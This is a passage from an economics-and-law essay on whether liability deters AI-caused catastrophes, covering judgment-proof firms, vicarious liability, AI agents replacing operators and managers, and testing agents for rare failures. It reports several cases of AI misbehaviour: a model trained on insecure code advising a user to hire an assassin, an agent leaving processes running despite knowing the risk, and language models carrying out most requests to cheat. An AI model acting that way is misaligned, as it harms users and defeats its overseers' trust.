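The company may also have to cover other parties' losses. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. Such a promise could help a small deployer's victims get paid. But if one fault struck thousands of customers on the same day, all of them would be relying on the same $210 billion.

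Anthropic's prospectus told investors that its insurance might fall short. *Anthropic's risk factors include the end of humanity* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company's existing policies also "may not provide sufficient coverage." Insurance has already fallen short on a smaller bill, as it did not pay the whole of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

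Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for leaving one out. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about who would pay, because the company knows its own policies and had no obvious reason to make them look worse. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus as a whole plays down the danger.

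### What a very valuable company has to lose

A company's owners can lose much more than the cash that victims could collect. Anthropic's shareholders own a company worth $1.5 trillion, and they would lose all of that value if a catastrophe destroyed it. Trout similarly criticizes the judgment-proof model for counting only a firm's current assets and leaving out its future profits, the privileges it would lose in bankruptcy and anything its leaders value besides money.

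This reply is strong for losses in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A firm with $1.5 trillion at stake has every financial reason to prevent a $100 billion accident. Even if the loss were $3.5 trillion, the firm's stake would be 43% of the harm, which is above the 37% threshold at which a firm complies with a negligence standard in the earlier illustration. Under strict liability it would still take too little care, but the shortfall would be much smaller than for a firm whose owners had only its cash to lose. A high valuation gives the firm less incentive to limit the size of a disaster, because shareholders lose the same $1.5 trillion whether the public loses $2 trillion or $10 trillion.

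The future profits that make Anthropic worth protecting also give it a reason to hurry. Its $1.5 trillion valuation is about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate of sales, so most of that value depends on future growth, which a competitor could take. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic may delay or withhold a model that needs more safety testing, and that the company warned investors this could hurt its competitive position.

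Suppose that delaying a model's release would cost a $1.5 trillion company 2% of its value, but would lower by one percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the company and do $3.5 trillion of harm. Shareholders would avoid $15 billion in expected losses but give up $30 billion, so they would prefer to release the model without delay. The public would avoid $35 billion in expected harm, and much of the shareholders' $30 billion would not be a loss to society because it would go to competitors. The numbers are invented, but they show that a company can have an enormous amount to lose and still reject a worthwhile precaution.

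Trout concludes that this kind of competition distorts the largest developers' decisions more than any inability to pay. He had argued the opposite in earlier work and says the result surprised him. As part of his case, he asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of an accident, and he expects that they would not. This is only an intuition, but it is plausible, and it fits the fact that Anthropic has become far more able to pay since mid-2025 without the race obviously slowing.

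Trout's conclusion holds for developers with a great deal of money and for losses of the size he tested. It does not cover small deployers, which may have no valuable future to protect. It also does not fully cover losses in the trillions, which even Anthropic could not pay in full, so the limit on what a developer can pay again adds to the pressure from competition.

### If the government is expected to step in

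Shareholders have less reason to fear a catastrophe if they expect the government to rescue the company afterwards. Economists call the resulting drop in care "charity hazard". According to Trout, it requires both a disaster large enough to force the government to respond and an industry that the government considers too important to let fail. Many of the catastrophes that experts fear from AI would meet the first condition. Trout thinks the second is becoming more likely as American administrations of both parties come to treat AI as vital to the economy and national security.

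If shareholders in a $1.5 trillion company put the chance of a full rescue at one half, their expected loss in a catastrophe falls to $750 billion. That is 21% of a $3.5 trillion harm, well below the 37% threshold. A high valuation could therefore be much less reassuring if shareholders think the government might rescue the company, even if it never does.

The effect depends on whom the government rescues. If officials keep the company's computers running but let the shareholders lose everything, the owners have as much reason to be careful as before. The same is true if the government compensates victims only for what the bankrupt company could not pay. The company takes less care when public money replaces a payment it would otherwise have made, or when cheap loans and government contracts restore the value of its shares. Help during the emergency also reduces care if the company never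 pays for it. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and funds, although Trout found little sign that they kept much public money in the end.

A disaster could also turn the government against the industry. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry faced a public and regulatory backlash that slowed its expansion and cut its profits. Trout points out that a company expecting this treatment can hardly count on a bailout. Anthropic has particular reason to be unsure of one. Nolan reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using its technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, and that the government then designated it a national security risk. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among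 the political risks in the prospectus. Nationalisation after a catastrophe could rescue shareholders or leave them with nothing, depending on the price the government paid for their shares.

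## When a firm's liability must reach an AI that cannot be punished

An AI agent cannot pay for a disaster, but neither can most employees. A nuclear plant operator earns a salary and could cause hundreds of millions of dollars of injuries with one mistake. Lorry drivers, nurses and refinery technicians can also do more harm in a minute than a lifetime of wages would cover. Firms have always let such people make dangerous decisions, and when they cause harm, the law holds the employer liable. If that works for a technician with $20,000 in the bank, it is not obvious why it should fail for software that owns nothing. This is a serious objection to the idea that AI agents create a new judgment-proof problem, and for some firms it is correct.

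### Charging the employer

Lewis Kornhauser (1982) and Alan Sykes (1981, 1984) worked out when vicarious liability makes employees more careful. It has no effect if the employee could pay any judgment in full and could bargain easily with the employer, because the two would agree to split the cost of accidents the same way whichever of them was legally liable.

Holding a firm liable for harm its employee causes matters when the employee cannot pay. Suppose a delivery driver with $20,000 has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million crash. If only the driver were liable, $980,000 of the victims' losses would go uncompensated. The firm and the driver could split the expected saving of $9,800 a year. Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, points out that the two would then gain by leaving the driver uninsured, and that a business might deliberately use agents who cannot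 pay. An AI agent would suit this purpose because victims who could sue only the agent would collect nothing.

Once the firm is liable too, it can no longer profit from the driver's poverty, provided the two together can pay the damages. Whether the driver then takes proper care depends on what the firm can observe. If it can monitor driving cheaply, it can set a speed limit, put a recorder in the van and dismiss anyone who disobeys. Sykes shows that this normally restores the right level of care, however poor the driver is. Even a small penalty can work if the driver knows that the firm will notice speeding and punish it, whereas a penalty that follows only a crash deters little when crashes are rare.

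If the firm cannot observe how carefully a driver drives, it can only reward the driver for avoiding a crash or impose a penalty after one, and a driver with no money has little to forfeit. Sykes thought vicarious liability could make matters worse. It makes each driver more expensive to employ, so wages might fall, and drivers would then have less to lose if they were fired. Kornhauser objected that a firm able to cut wages would already have done so. Sykes replied that this assumes that workers have no bargaining power and are in unlimited supply at the going wage. They agreed that a firm might instead overpay its drivers to give them more to lose, though Sykes doubted many firms would.

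Holding the firm liable has advantages even where it cannot control how much care is taken. In *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a review of this literature, Kraakman (1998) notes that a firm facing the full cost of accidents will not expand a dangerous business too far. He also credits Kornhauser with the point that victims may be unable to tell which of a firm's many employees caused an accident. If the firm is liable, victims don't have to find out, and the firm is better able to do so.

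### Paying an operator to have more to lose

Shavell (1997) studies overpayment in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability Given the Limited Ability of Corporations*. In his model, the firm is strictly liable for accidents but cannot see how careful its employees are. It sees only whether an accident happens, so it sets a wage that it pays in full if there is no accident and lowers if there is one. The employee has no savings, so the lower wage cannot be negative.

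Care is a burden to the employee, with a personal cost of c(x) for care x. An accident has probability p(x), and it costs the employee the gap g between the two wages. The employee therefore adds care until

−p′(x)g = c′(x)

where the left side is the expected wage saved by a little more care and the right side is the extra burden. A firm that must pay damages d for an accident would like the employee to use d in place of g. It can arrange this for small accidents by cutting pay by the amount of the damages. For large ones it runs out of wage to cut.

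In Shavell's example, the market wage for a nuclear plant operator is $50,000, but the firm may do better to pay $70,000. An operator with more to lose takes more care, which may lower the firm's expected liability by more than the extra $20,000.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose an accident would do $500 million of harm and the operator would lose a year's pay, g dollars. Let x now be the operator's effort in dollars a year, and let the probability of an accident again be 0.01e^(−x/10). The probability is then 1% without any care, and every further $23 of effort divides it by ten. The operator then chooses enough effort to bring the probability down to 10/g.

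| Arrangement | Operator's effort | Yearly probability of accident | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market wage of $50,000 | $39 | 1 in 5,000 | $100,000 |
| Wage of $70,000 | $42 | 1 in 7,000 | $71,000 |
| Wage of $120,000 | $48 | 1 in 12,000 | $42,000 |
| Firm sees and directs the care | $131 | 1 in 50 million | $10 |

The raise to $70,000 pays for itself, since it saves the firm about $29,000 in expected liability. But the operator makes very little effort in any of the first three rows. Someone who has a 1-in-7,000 chance of losing $70,000 has an expected loss of $10, and will not go to much trouble to avoid it. Wage incentives are particularly weak against tail risk because the threat of dismissal matters less to the operator when accidents are rarer, even if the harm is enormous.

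There is also a wide range of liability over which higher damages don't make the operator more careful. Shavell proved that this range lies between two thresholds. Up to the lower one, about $50,000 in the illustration, the firm can match the wage gap to the damages and gets the care it wants. Between the two, the firm pays no premium. The upper threshold is $250 million, so an operator at a firm liable for $200 million is no more careful than one at a firm liable for $100,000. Above the upper threshold, the firm pays a premium and gets more care, but still less than it would choose if it could see what the operator was doing.

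Even a fully liable firm may pay too small a premium. A premium is an expense for the firm, but for society it only moves money from the firm to the operator. Raising the premium from $70,000 to $120,000 would cut expected harm by another $30,000 at almost no social cost, but the firm would have to spend $50,000. Premiums also push the price of electricity above its true cost, so customers buy too little. Higher damages would reduce the first problem but worsen the second, so the ideal damages could be higher or lower than the harm. Shavell considered this mainly a theoretical curiosity. A court would need to know a great deal to make the adjustment, and raising damages would also lead the firm to spend too much on equipment, so he concluded that damages should ordinarily equal the harm.

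### An AI agent at the controls

The formula describes an operator who finds care a burden and has to be paid to take it. The wage gap is meant to narrow the conflict between the operator's interest in an easier shift and the firm's interest in avoiding an accident. If an AI agent replaces the operator, the wage gap is zero, but the agent need not have any interest in an easier shift, so the formula does not show that it will take no care. The agent's care uses computing time, slows production or requires more frequent inspections, and the firm pays for all of these.

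The firm can also control an AI agent in ways it cannot control a person. It can choose the agent's objective, including how heavily an accident counts against a profitable month. It can run the agent through thousands of simulated emergencies before letting it operate a real plant. It can also restrict the agent, for example by building the controls so that the agent cannot switch off the cooling. If these methods work, the firm is in the last row of the table, where it decides how much care the agent takes, as it would with a well-supervised driver who keeps to the speed limit.

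This reasoning supports what may be called the pass-through claim, which is that an agent nobody can punish adds no distortion of its own if the firm is liable for the full harm, can pay for it, and can specify and check the agent's care. Under those conditions the agent's lack of assets does not matter, just as the driver's did not in Sykes's analysis of observable care. The claim implies that some AI agents will be safer than the employees they replace, since the firm no longer relies on an operator's fear of losing $70,000. It also helps identify which condition has failed when AI agents are not safer.

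### When the firm would not owe the full harm

A firm that expects to pay for only half the harm from a disaster will direct its agent to take only as much care as that half justifies. When the agent is a human employee, the firm is vicariously liable for wrongs committed within the "scope of employment". Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that this test fits AI badly. Courts use it to separate the employer's business from the employee's own failings and private purposes, and even drunkenness can fall within the scope of employment for a sailor but not for a truck driver. An AI agent does not get drunk or tired, so courts would have little to separate from the firm's business.

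That is a defect in one legal doctrine, and a legislature could repair it by making firms strictly liable for what their agents do. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, identify a more general obstacle. Few legal systems hold anyone responsible for acts they could not foresee or could not prevent, and even strict product liability has such exceptions. Firms are also giving agents increasingly broad instructions, which makes unforeseen acts more likely. These exceptions could matter most for rare disasters. A company whose agent causes an unprecedented disaster has a much better argument that the harm was unforeseeable than a company whose plant spills solvent every few years.

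Responsibility may also be spread over several companies, because one trains the model, another runs it and a third builds it into a product. This brings back Kornhauser's problem of identifying the culprit, since holding the employer liable spares victims from having to identify the responsible employee but not the responsible company. If they can't identify the company, the firms that could have prevented the loss won't pay for all of it.

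### A faithful agent of a firm that cannot pay

Suppose engineers at the chemical company with $50 million have perfect control over their AI agent. They could make it count the full expected harm of an explosion, and it would then keep the inspections. But this would cost shareholders $950,000 a year, which is the $1 million saved by skipping inspections minus the company's own expected loss of $50,000. If the engineers instead make the agent count only what the company would pay, it will skip the inspections.

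Better alignment between the agent and the firm would not help, because the problem is the limit on how much the firm can lose. The owners would have had the same incentive if they had drawn up the schedule themselves. A more capable agent might make things worse by finding gambles that a human manager would have missed, such as a process that is slightly cheaper in ordinary years but catastrophic in very rare ones.

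A firm with few assets can still be safer with an AI agent than with an employee. If the nuclear plant's owner had only $50 million, it would pay the human operator no premium, and the yearly chance of an accident would be 1 in 5,000. An AI agent directed to protect the firm's $50 million would reduce that chance to 1 in 5 million. This is ten times the risk that a fully liable firm would accept, but a thousandth of the risk with the human operator.

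The difference is whether the precaution burdens the operator or the company. Watching the dials takes effort, so an operator with little at stake does too little of it, and an AI agent can correct this. Stopping the plant for inspection, by contrast, costs the company profit. A salaried manager doesn't pocket the $1 million from skipping inspections and may have personal reasons to refuse to skip them, so replacing that manager with an agent that counts only the company's money could remove a safeguard. The pass-through claim doesn't rule this out, because its conclusion of no added distortion applies only when the firm can pay.

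### Checking an agent for rare failures

The third condition has two parts: specifying the care and checking that the agent takes it. Hadfield and Koh compare specification to writing a contract, since a designer cannot write down the right reward for every situation, just as a contract cannot cover every eventuality. They say designers can "ostensibly" build AI agents that do not shirk, but add that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and the model then also advised a user with marital trouble to hire an assassin. A firm that had tested only the model's code would have missed this advice.

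A company can easily check its agent's everyday care. It can log every instruction the agent gives to the plant and see at once whether the agent ordered this month's inspection. In Sykes's terms, that care is cheaply observable, and the agent may be easier to supervise than any employee. Care against a rare disaster is harder to observe because it consists largely of what the agent would do in circumstances that almost never arise, so the company learns little about it from years of flawless operation.

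To be 95% confident that an agent causes a disaster less than once in a thousand years of operation, testers need about 3,000 simulated years without a disaster. For a limit of once in ten thousand years, they need about 30,000. The simulations must also closely resemble the real plant, including combinations of faults that nobody has seen yet.

A firm that cannot pay for the disaster has less reason to do this testing in the cases that need more of it. In the earlier comparison, each of the three risks has an expected harm of $100 million, and the firm is worth $10 billion.

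| Risk | Failure-free trials needed to rule it out | Firm's expected payment | Most the firm would spend per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of $10 billion | 300 | $100 million | $333,000 |
| 0.1% chance of $100 billion | 3,000 | $10 million | $3,300 |
| 0.01% chance of $1 trillion | 30,000 | $1 million | $33 |

Each time the loss grows tenfold and becomes ten times rarer, the firm needs ten times as many trials and has a tenth as much to gain from them, so the most it would spend on each trial falls a hundredfold. A firm that could pay for any of these losses would also need the most trials for the rarest one, but it would still spend up to $3,300 on each. So the conditions of the pass-through claim are not independent, because a firm that cannot pay also loses much of its reason to find out whether its agent is safe.

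Instead of waiting for a disaster to happen by chance, testers can stage an emergency. They can feed the agent a false pressure reading or a manager's order to ignore an alarm, and repeat the test thousands of times, which no employer could do with an employee. The method works for dangers that someone has thought of, provided that the agent behaves in the test as it would in the plant. Cheong and colleagues report research in which agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently on repeated runs. They also describe an agent that correctly explained the danger of leaving processes running indefinitely but did nothing about the ones it had started, so testers can learn more by watching how an agent acts than by asking it about a risk.

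Restricting what an agent can do reduces the need to test it. If the agent cannot cancel an inspection, the firm doesn't have to know whether it would cancel one if it could. But someone must still recognise in advance which actions could lead to catastrophe, and every restriction removes some of the flexibility the firm bought the agent for.

Human operators aren't tested for 3,000 years either, so it would be unfair to reject AI agents for failing that standard. A human operator's blind spot affects only one plant, but Hadfield and Koh point out that copies of the same AI agent, within a firm or across many firms, may make the same mistakes at the same time. A flaw too rare for one company to detect could then cause accidents at many plants at once, and the resulting loss is more likely to exceed what the developer can pay.

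A firm may also have a legal reason not to test its AI agent for rare failures. Kraakman describes work by Jennifer Arlen showing that when misconduct is hard to detect, an employer that monitors its staff may raise its own chance of being held liable, because monitoring produces evidence. Test records for an AI agent could have the same effect. If a company found a one-in-ten-thousand failure and used the agent anyway, its records would give victims the evidence they need against it. Making the firm strictly liable whatever its tests showed would weaken this motive but not remove it, since the records could still help victims prove that the agent caused the harm.

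Even if checking fails altogether, liability can still affect whether the firm uses the agent. A company that would have to pay for all the harm from a disaster, but cannot tell how likely its agent is to cause one, has good reason to keep a human in charge or leave the job undone. Kraakman describes this effect on activity level for employers who cannot control their employees' care. The effect depends on the company being able to pay, so it would be weak for the chemical company with $50 million.

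### Where the critics disagree

Several writers describe AI itself as judgment-proof or beyond deterrence. Most of the apparent conflict with the pass-through claim disappears once it is clear whom they expect liability to influence. According to its publisher, Kovac's 2020 book is about the "judgment proofness of autonomous decision-making", which attributes the problem to the machine. His 2021 article more precisely attributes it to the limited assets of the people and companies involved with AI, which he argues may stop liability from deterring harm and compensating victims if AI develops in ways its designers did not intend.

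In that argument, the designers have lost control of what the AI does, and the responsible parties cannot pay for the resulting harm. The pass-through claim also predicts trouble in those circumstances, so it is consistent with Kovac's diagnosis. The two views differ in emphasis and remedy. Kovac concludes that the debate comes down to efficient safety regulation before any harm occurs, and he opposes creating a new legal personality for AI. The pass-through claim gives liability a larger role wherever firms are rich and their agents controllable. For a poor firm with a controllable agent, both views support regulation or some other remedy because the firm cannot pay, a problem that has nothing to do with AI.

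Cheong and colleagues argue that imposing liability on an AI agent would not make it safer, since it has nothing to lose. The pass-through claim is consistent with this, since it requires only that the firm be liable. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous earlier version of their paper, says that "Liability cannot discipline models directly" and argues that the company providing an agent would have to take full responsibility for the agent's actions. The later version likewise holds that liability should rest with whoever can best manage the risk, even though the employment doctrine does not fit.

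The main disagreement is about dangers that nobody has specified. Cheong and colleagues argue that for an AI agent, care is no longer a standard for judging conduct but a design specification, which someone must "anticipate and encode in advance". A plant operator who fears losing a job, or dying at work, has a reason to investigate a strange noise that isn't in any manual, even if the employer doesn't know that the noise matters. Penalties that depend on the outcome therefore have an advantage over orders, because the employer can leave the employee to discover which precautions are worth taking.

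The wage example suggests that this advantage is small when the employee's only stake is a salary and the accident is very unlikely. Other personal stakes might make it much larger. A firm could try to reproduce the advantage by giving the agent a general aim of avoiding losses, instead of a list of precautions, and relying on it to investigate the strange noise without being told to. Success would depend on how the agent applies that aim in situations its designers never considered, which are also the hardest for the firm to check.

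## What human managers stand to lose, and what changes when they delegate

Managers can fear prison, professional disgrace or remorse even when their company's loss is capped. They also tend to diversify their wealth too little. A chief executive may hold most of a family's savings in the employer's shares, whereas a shareholder with stakes in fifty companies can absorb the failure of one. A lawsuit can hurt directors even if it never reaches judgment. *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Firms' Choice of External Growth* lists lost money, damaged reputation and social shame among the possible harms.

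### Why the state punishes employees as well as firms

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argued that the state has reason to punish employees even if firms already pay for the harm, because it can impose harsher penalties than a firm can. A firm can dismiss an employee or sue for the little that the employee owns. The state can imprison employees outright or threaten them with jail if they don't pay a fine, and someone facing jail may empty a bank account and borrow from relatives.

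In one example, an employee can take care at a personal cost of $2,000, which lowers the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1%. Care is worthwhile because it reduces expected harm by $15,000. But after an accident, the firm can at most withhold the employee's wage of about $32,000. Cutting the chance of that loss by three percentage points is worth less than $1,000 to the employee, who therefore takes no care. If the state also fines the employee $100,000 after an accident, care becomes worth about $4,000 to the employee, who then takes it. The firm must pay a higher wage to offset the risk of a fine, but its total cost per employee still falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because accidents become rarer.

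Polinsky and Shavell would hold the firm strictly liable but punish employees only for negligence. Careful employees then escape punishment, so the threat of prison can deter negligence without anyone being imprisoned, and the firm pays for the accidents that happen despite their care. But courts make mistakes, and employees who fear a wrongful conviction may take too much care or refuse work that is worth doing.

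The firm in this model can always pay. If it had only $20,000 for victims to collect, care would save it just $600 in expected damages, so it would not spend $2,000 on care for its own sake. The employee would still take care, because the fine alone makes care worth $3,000 to them. Now suppose an AI agent replaces the employee, and the same care costs the firm $2,000. A firm that could pay the full $500,000 would direct the agent to take care. Punishing the employee had made up for that firm's poor supervision, and the agent may not need such punishment. At the firm with $20,000, the employee's punishment was the only reason anyone took care. That firm would not direct the agent to take care, and the chance of an accident would rise from 1% to 4%.

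### A manager in the $100 billion illustration

The earlier illustration, with its invented $100 billion accident, can include a manager who decides how much care the firm takes. Suppose the manager holds a share a of the firm's profits and would personally lose s in a disaster, on top of the fall in the value of that share. The amount s puts a money value on prison, a ruined career and a guilty conscience. Each dollar of care costs the manager a, and a disaster costs ay + s, where y is again the firm's assets. The manager therefore minimises

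ax + p(x)(ay + s)

Dividing this by a gives x + p(x)(y + s/a), which is what a firm with assets of y + s/a would minimise. If the firm's assets (y) are $1 billion, the manager's share (a) is 1% and the personal loss (s) is $10 million, the manager acts as if the firm had $2 billion. Spending on care rises from zero to about $7 million, which halves the probability of the accident from 1% to 0.5%.

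An AI agent that counts only the firm's money has no s, so care returns to zero. Shareholders avoid $7 million of precautions and add $5 million to their own expected loss, so replacing the manager saves them about $2 million. Expected harm rises by $500 million. This can happen without anyone at the firm intending it, because the agent would look cheaper to run than the manager and in most years would be cheaper.

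A smaller profit share makes this manager more careful, because precautions then cost the manager less. With a share of 0.1%, the same $10 million stake adds $10 billion to the firm's apparent assets, and care rises to $24 million. With a share of 0.01%, the manager would take slightly more care than is best for society. The usual advice to give managers shares so that they think like owners is therefore poor when the owners can avoid paying for most of the harm. But the formula leaves out the budgets that real managers on a plain salary have to meet and the bosses they have to please.

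Managers' personal stakes also have a ceiling. Nobody can serve more than one lifetime in prison, so fear of prison gives a manager no more reason to avoid a $100 billion disaster than a $10 billion one. Polinsky and Shavell add that an employee may hide a mistake or escape blame as one member of a team. A 50% chance of escaping would halve s. At a firm with $10 billion, the manager with a 1% share and $10 million at stake would add only about $1 million to the $23 million the firm would spend anyway. Managers' fears therefore make the most difference at firms with few assets.

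### What failure costs the person in charge

Research on bankrupt companies gives a rough idea of how large s might be. *How costly is corporate bankruptcy for the CEO?* (Eckbo, Thorburn and Wang, 2016) traced what happened to chief executives after large companies filed for bankruptcy. The sample covered 322 public companies between 1996 and 2007, according to *The CEO and corporate bankruptcy* (Folkestad, 2016). A third of the chief executives kept executive jobs, and their median change in pay was zero. Those who left executive work lost a median of $7 million in pay, five times what they had earned in a year. Eckbo and colleagues also found that chief executives who stayed until the filing lost a median of $11 million on their shares, but that loss enters the formula through the profit share, not through s.

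So $10 million is a reasonable estimate of what a chief executive loses if their career ends, but it is far too high for one who moves to another company. If the loss were $7 million, spending on care in the illustration would be about $5 million. A manager blamed for a deadly disaster would presumably lose more than one whose company goes bankrupt, since most bankruptcies don't kill anyone.

Managers' fear of losing their jobs may matter most when a company is already failing. In Gollier and colleagues' model, this is when owners stake everything on a "bet for resurrection". Eckbo and Thorburn (2002), in *Control Benefits and CEO Discipline in Automatic Bankruptcy Auctions*, studied Sweden, where a bankruptcy filing automatically ended the chief executive's employment. The median chief executive lost 40% of their income. They argue that the private benefits of running a company and concern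 for reputation counteract shareholders' wish to gamble. An AI agent with no job to protect would not have this reason to refuse the gamble.

### Managers who play it safe

If managers are more cautious than shareholders, they should take less risk when shareholders have less control over them. Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Playing it Safe?*, tested this with laws that many American states passed in the 1980s to make hostile takeovers harder. Managers usually lose their jobs after a hostile takeover, so the laws weakened shareholders' control over them. Compared with similar firms elsewhere, the protected firms' share prices became about 5% less volatile. Their cash holdings rose by 13%, and they made 27% more acquisitions.

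Two-thirds of the extra acquisitions took the firm into a new industry, which spreads its risks. Investors disliked the deals, and the buyers' shares fell by an average of 1.2% around the announcements. The rise in acquisitions came mainly from firms closer to financial distress, firms whose managers owned a larger stake, and firms with chief executives under 55, who had long careers still to protect. The formula leaves out the effect of ownership because it treats the manager as risk-neutral, but someone with most of their wealth in one company has good reason to avoid risk. Takeover laws make an imperfect experiment, since firms had other defences and court rulings kept changing what the laws meant. But Gormley and Matsa reached the same results after allowing for court rulings and other state laws.

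In *Growing out of trouble?*, Gormley and Matsa studied firms that faced possible liability claims because their workers had handled chemicals newly identified as carcinogens. These firms, especially the financially weak ones, tended to buy large, unrelated businesses that produced plenty of cash. Gormley and Matsa attribute this mainly to managers' personal exposure to the firm's risk. The purchases were bad for shareholders, but they probably left more for sick workers to collect, whereas a purely judgment-proof firm might have moved its money out of their reach.

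This caution protects the company's survival, and any benefit to the public is incidental. Buying a profitable food business can help a company survive, for example, but it does not make a carcinogen less toxic. Share prices are also a poor guide to an event with a probability of one in a thousand, so managers could make their firm's ordinary results steadier without reducing its worst risk.

### Bonuses kept after a collapse

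Bank executives before 2008 are the standard example of managers with the opposite incentive. When Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed, each chief executive's shares were worth over $900 million less than at their peak. Many commentators concluded that pay could not have encouraged the gambling, because nobody would knowingly risk such a loss. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) examined how much money the top five executives at each bank had already taken out.

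| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the executives' holdings in 2000 | $800 million | $600 million |
| Cash from bonuses and share sales, 2000–2008 | $1.4 billion | $1 billion |
| Bonuses returned after the collapse | None | None |

Both teams came out far ahead, while shareholders who held their shares throughout lost most of their money. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that the executives could keep what they earned in good years, and so had reason to accept a higher chance of a huge loss at some unknown later date. They do not claim that pay caused the collapse. The executives evidently did not see it coming, since they still held many shares at the end.

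Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, examined 95 banks and found little evidence that bonuses were to blame. Banks that paid their chief executives a larger share of their pay in cash bonuses did no worse in the crisis. Chief executives did not sell their shares before the crisis, and they lost enormous sums. Banks whose chief executives had more money tied to the share price did worse, and an increase of one standard deviation in that stake was associated with returns 9.6 percentage points lower. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think these executives took risks that they believed shareholders would welcome but that turned out badly.

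Two famous failures can show that a pay scheme let executives profit from a gamble, but a study of 95 banks is better evidence on whether such schemes affected the outcome. That study offers little support for using loyal AI agents. A perfectly obedient agent would serve shareholders as the best-aligned chief executives tried to, and those executives' banks did not do better. Bank shareholders, like the owners of the chemical company, don't bear the whole loss. Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite research in which deposit insurance makes extra risk attractive to bank shareholders.

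If bankers underestimated the danger, their personal stakes could not have made them much more careful. In the illustration, a manager who believes the accident is half as likely as it is acts as if the $2 billion were $1 billion, and takes no care. Replacing that manager with an agent that estimates the probability correctly would not reduce care at this firm and would increase it at a richer one.

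### Telling a machine to maximise profit

Conscience is part of s in the formula, although money is a poor measure of it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues observed it more directly in the 13 experiments of *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In the first, 597 people in the United States each watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported, so they earned the most if a six was reported each time. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple computer program report for them, and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

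| How participants acted | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same figures. Köbis and colleagues explain that the dial and the example data let people profit from a lie without explicitly asking for one. Turning a dial towards profit is close to how the chemical company instructed its agent.

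In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either another person or a language model. In the die task, they were no more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person. Another task involved declaring income, with the tax going to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though obeying earned them money. The models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. In the tax task, about a third of each group declared everything despite their instructions. Many of the remaining people declared part of the income, which the models hardly ever did.

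The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about newer ones. A general reminder about honesty often failed to stop the misreporting. A flat ban on it, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. Such a ban is practical for a die roll, but a firm can't easily ban a catastrophic shortcut that nobody has thought of.

None of these participants faced a small chance of a very large loss. Cheating earned them a few cents for certain, so the experiments do not show that delegation makes people accept more tail risk. They are better evidence of how conscience can stop restraining a chain of command. A manager who could never write "skip the inspections" might be comfortable writing "maximise earnings", and the engineer who might have objected no longer receives the order. Even without delegation, conscience may restrain people less when they take tail risks,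 since a manager who gambles with a one-in-a-thousand chance will probably hurt no one. Köbis and colleagues also cite contrary work by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, in which delegating to artificial agents made people cooperate more when they faced a shared risk.

### Whether a manager must be accountable

In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee (2026), a law professor at the University of Florida, argues that nobody should run a firm without being subject to duty and accountability, and that this rules out any autonomous system on which the law cannot impose them. Owners could meet this condition by writing a manager's duties into a contract, keeping some decisions for themselves, monitoring the AI and reserving the power to remove it. Rhee expects owners to have a reason to monitor the AI because they could be liable to outsiders themselves.

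In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, Rhee (2024) proposes letting advanced AI systems become legal persons and manage private, noncorporate firms, subject to registration, capital requirements and rules for removal. Rhee would keep corporations under human management because they can do more damage to the rest of society.

The duties Rhee has in mind are owed to the firm and its owners, which limits how well they can protect the town next to the chemical plant. If no law requires the monthly inspections, an AI manager could skip them and still serve the owners faithfully. Owners with limited liability also have little reason to monitor against losses they will never pay. Rhee's capital requirement addresses that problem more directly than the duties do. Confining AI managers to private firms might even make the problem worse, since many such firms have few assets and could still cause a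 very large accident. Accountability reduces tail risk when the manager has to answer to people outside the firm, as a manager facing a criminal court does.

A post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2024) judges an AI system by whether it can achieve the results the law is meant to secure from a company's directors, whether or not it fits the theory of what a director is. The post proposes AI systems as independent directors who would work alongside human ones. By that standard, an agent that keeps the inspections is a good manager even though it cannot fear prison. This is sensible where results are easy to see. For rare disasters, though, a firm might need thousands of simulated years to learn whether its agent is safe, and a manager who fears punishment is valuable partly because the firm doesn't have to run that test.

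### When replacing a manager raises the risk

Both personal stakes and kept bonuses can go into the same formula. Suppose the manager still receives a share a of the savings from skipping precautions but bears only a smaller share b of the firm's loss, having already cashed out some pay or expecting to leave before anything goes wrong. The manager then acts as if the firm's assets were (by + s)/a. An AI agent that counts all of the firm's money uses y. The manager is the more careful of the two only if

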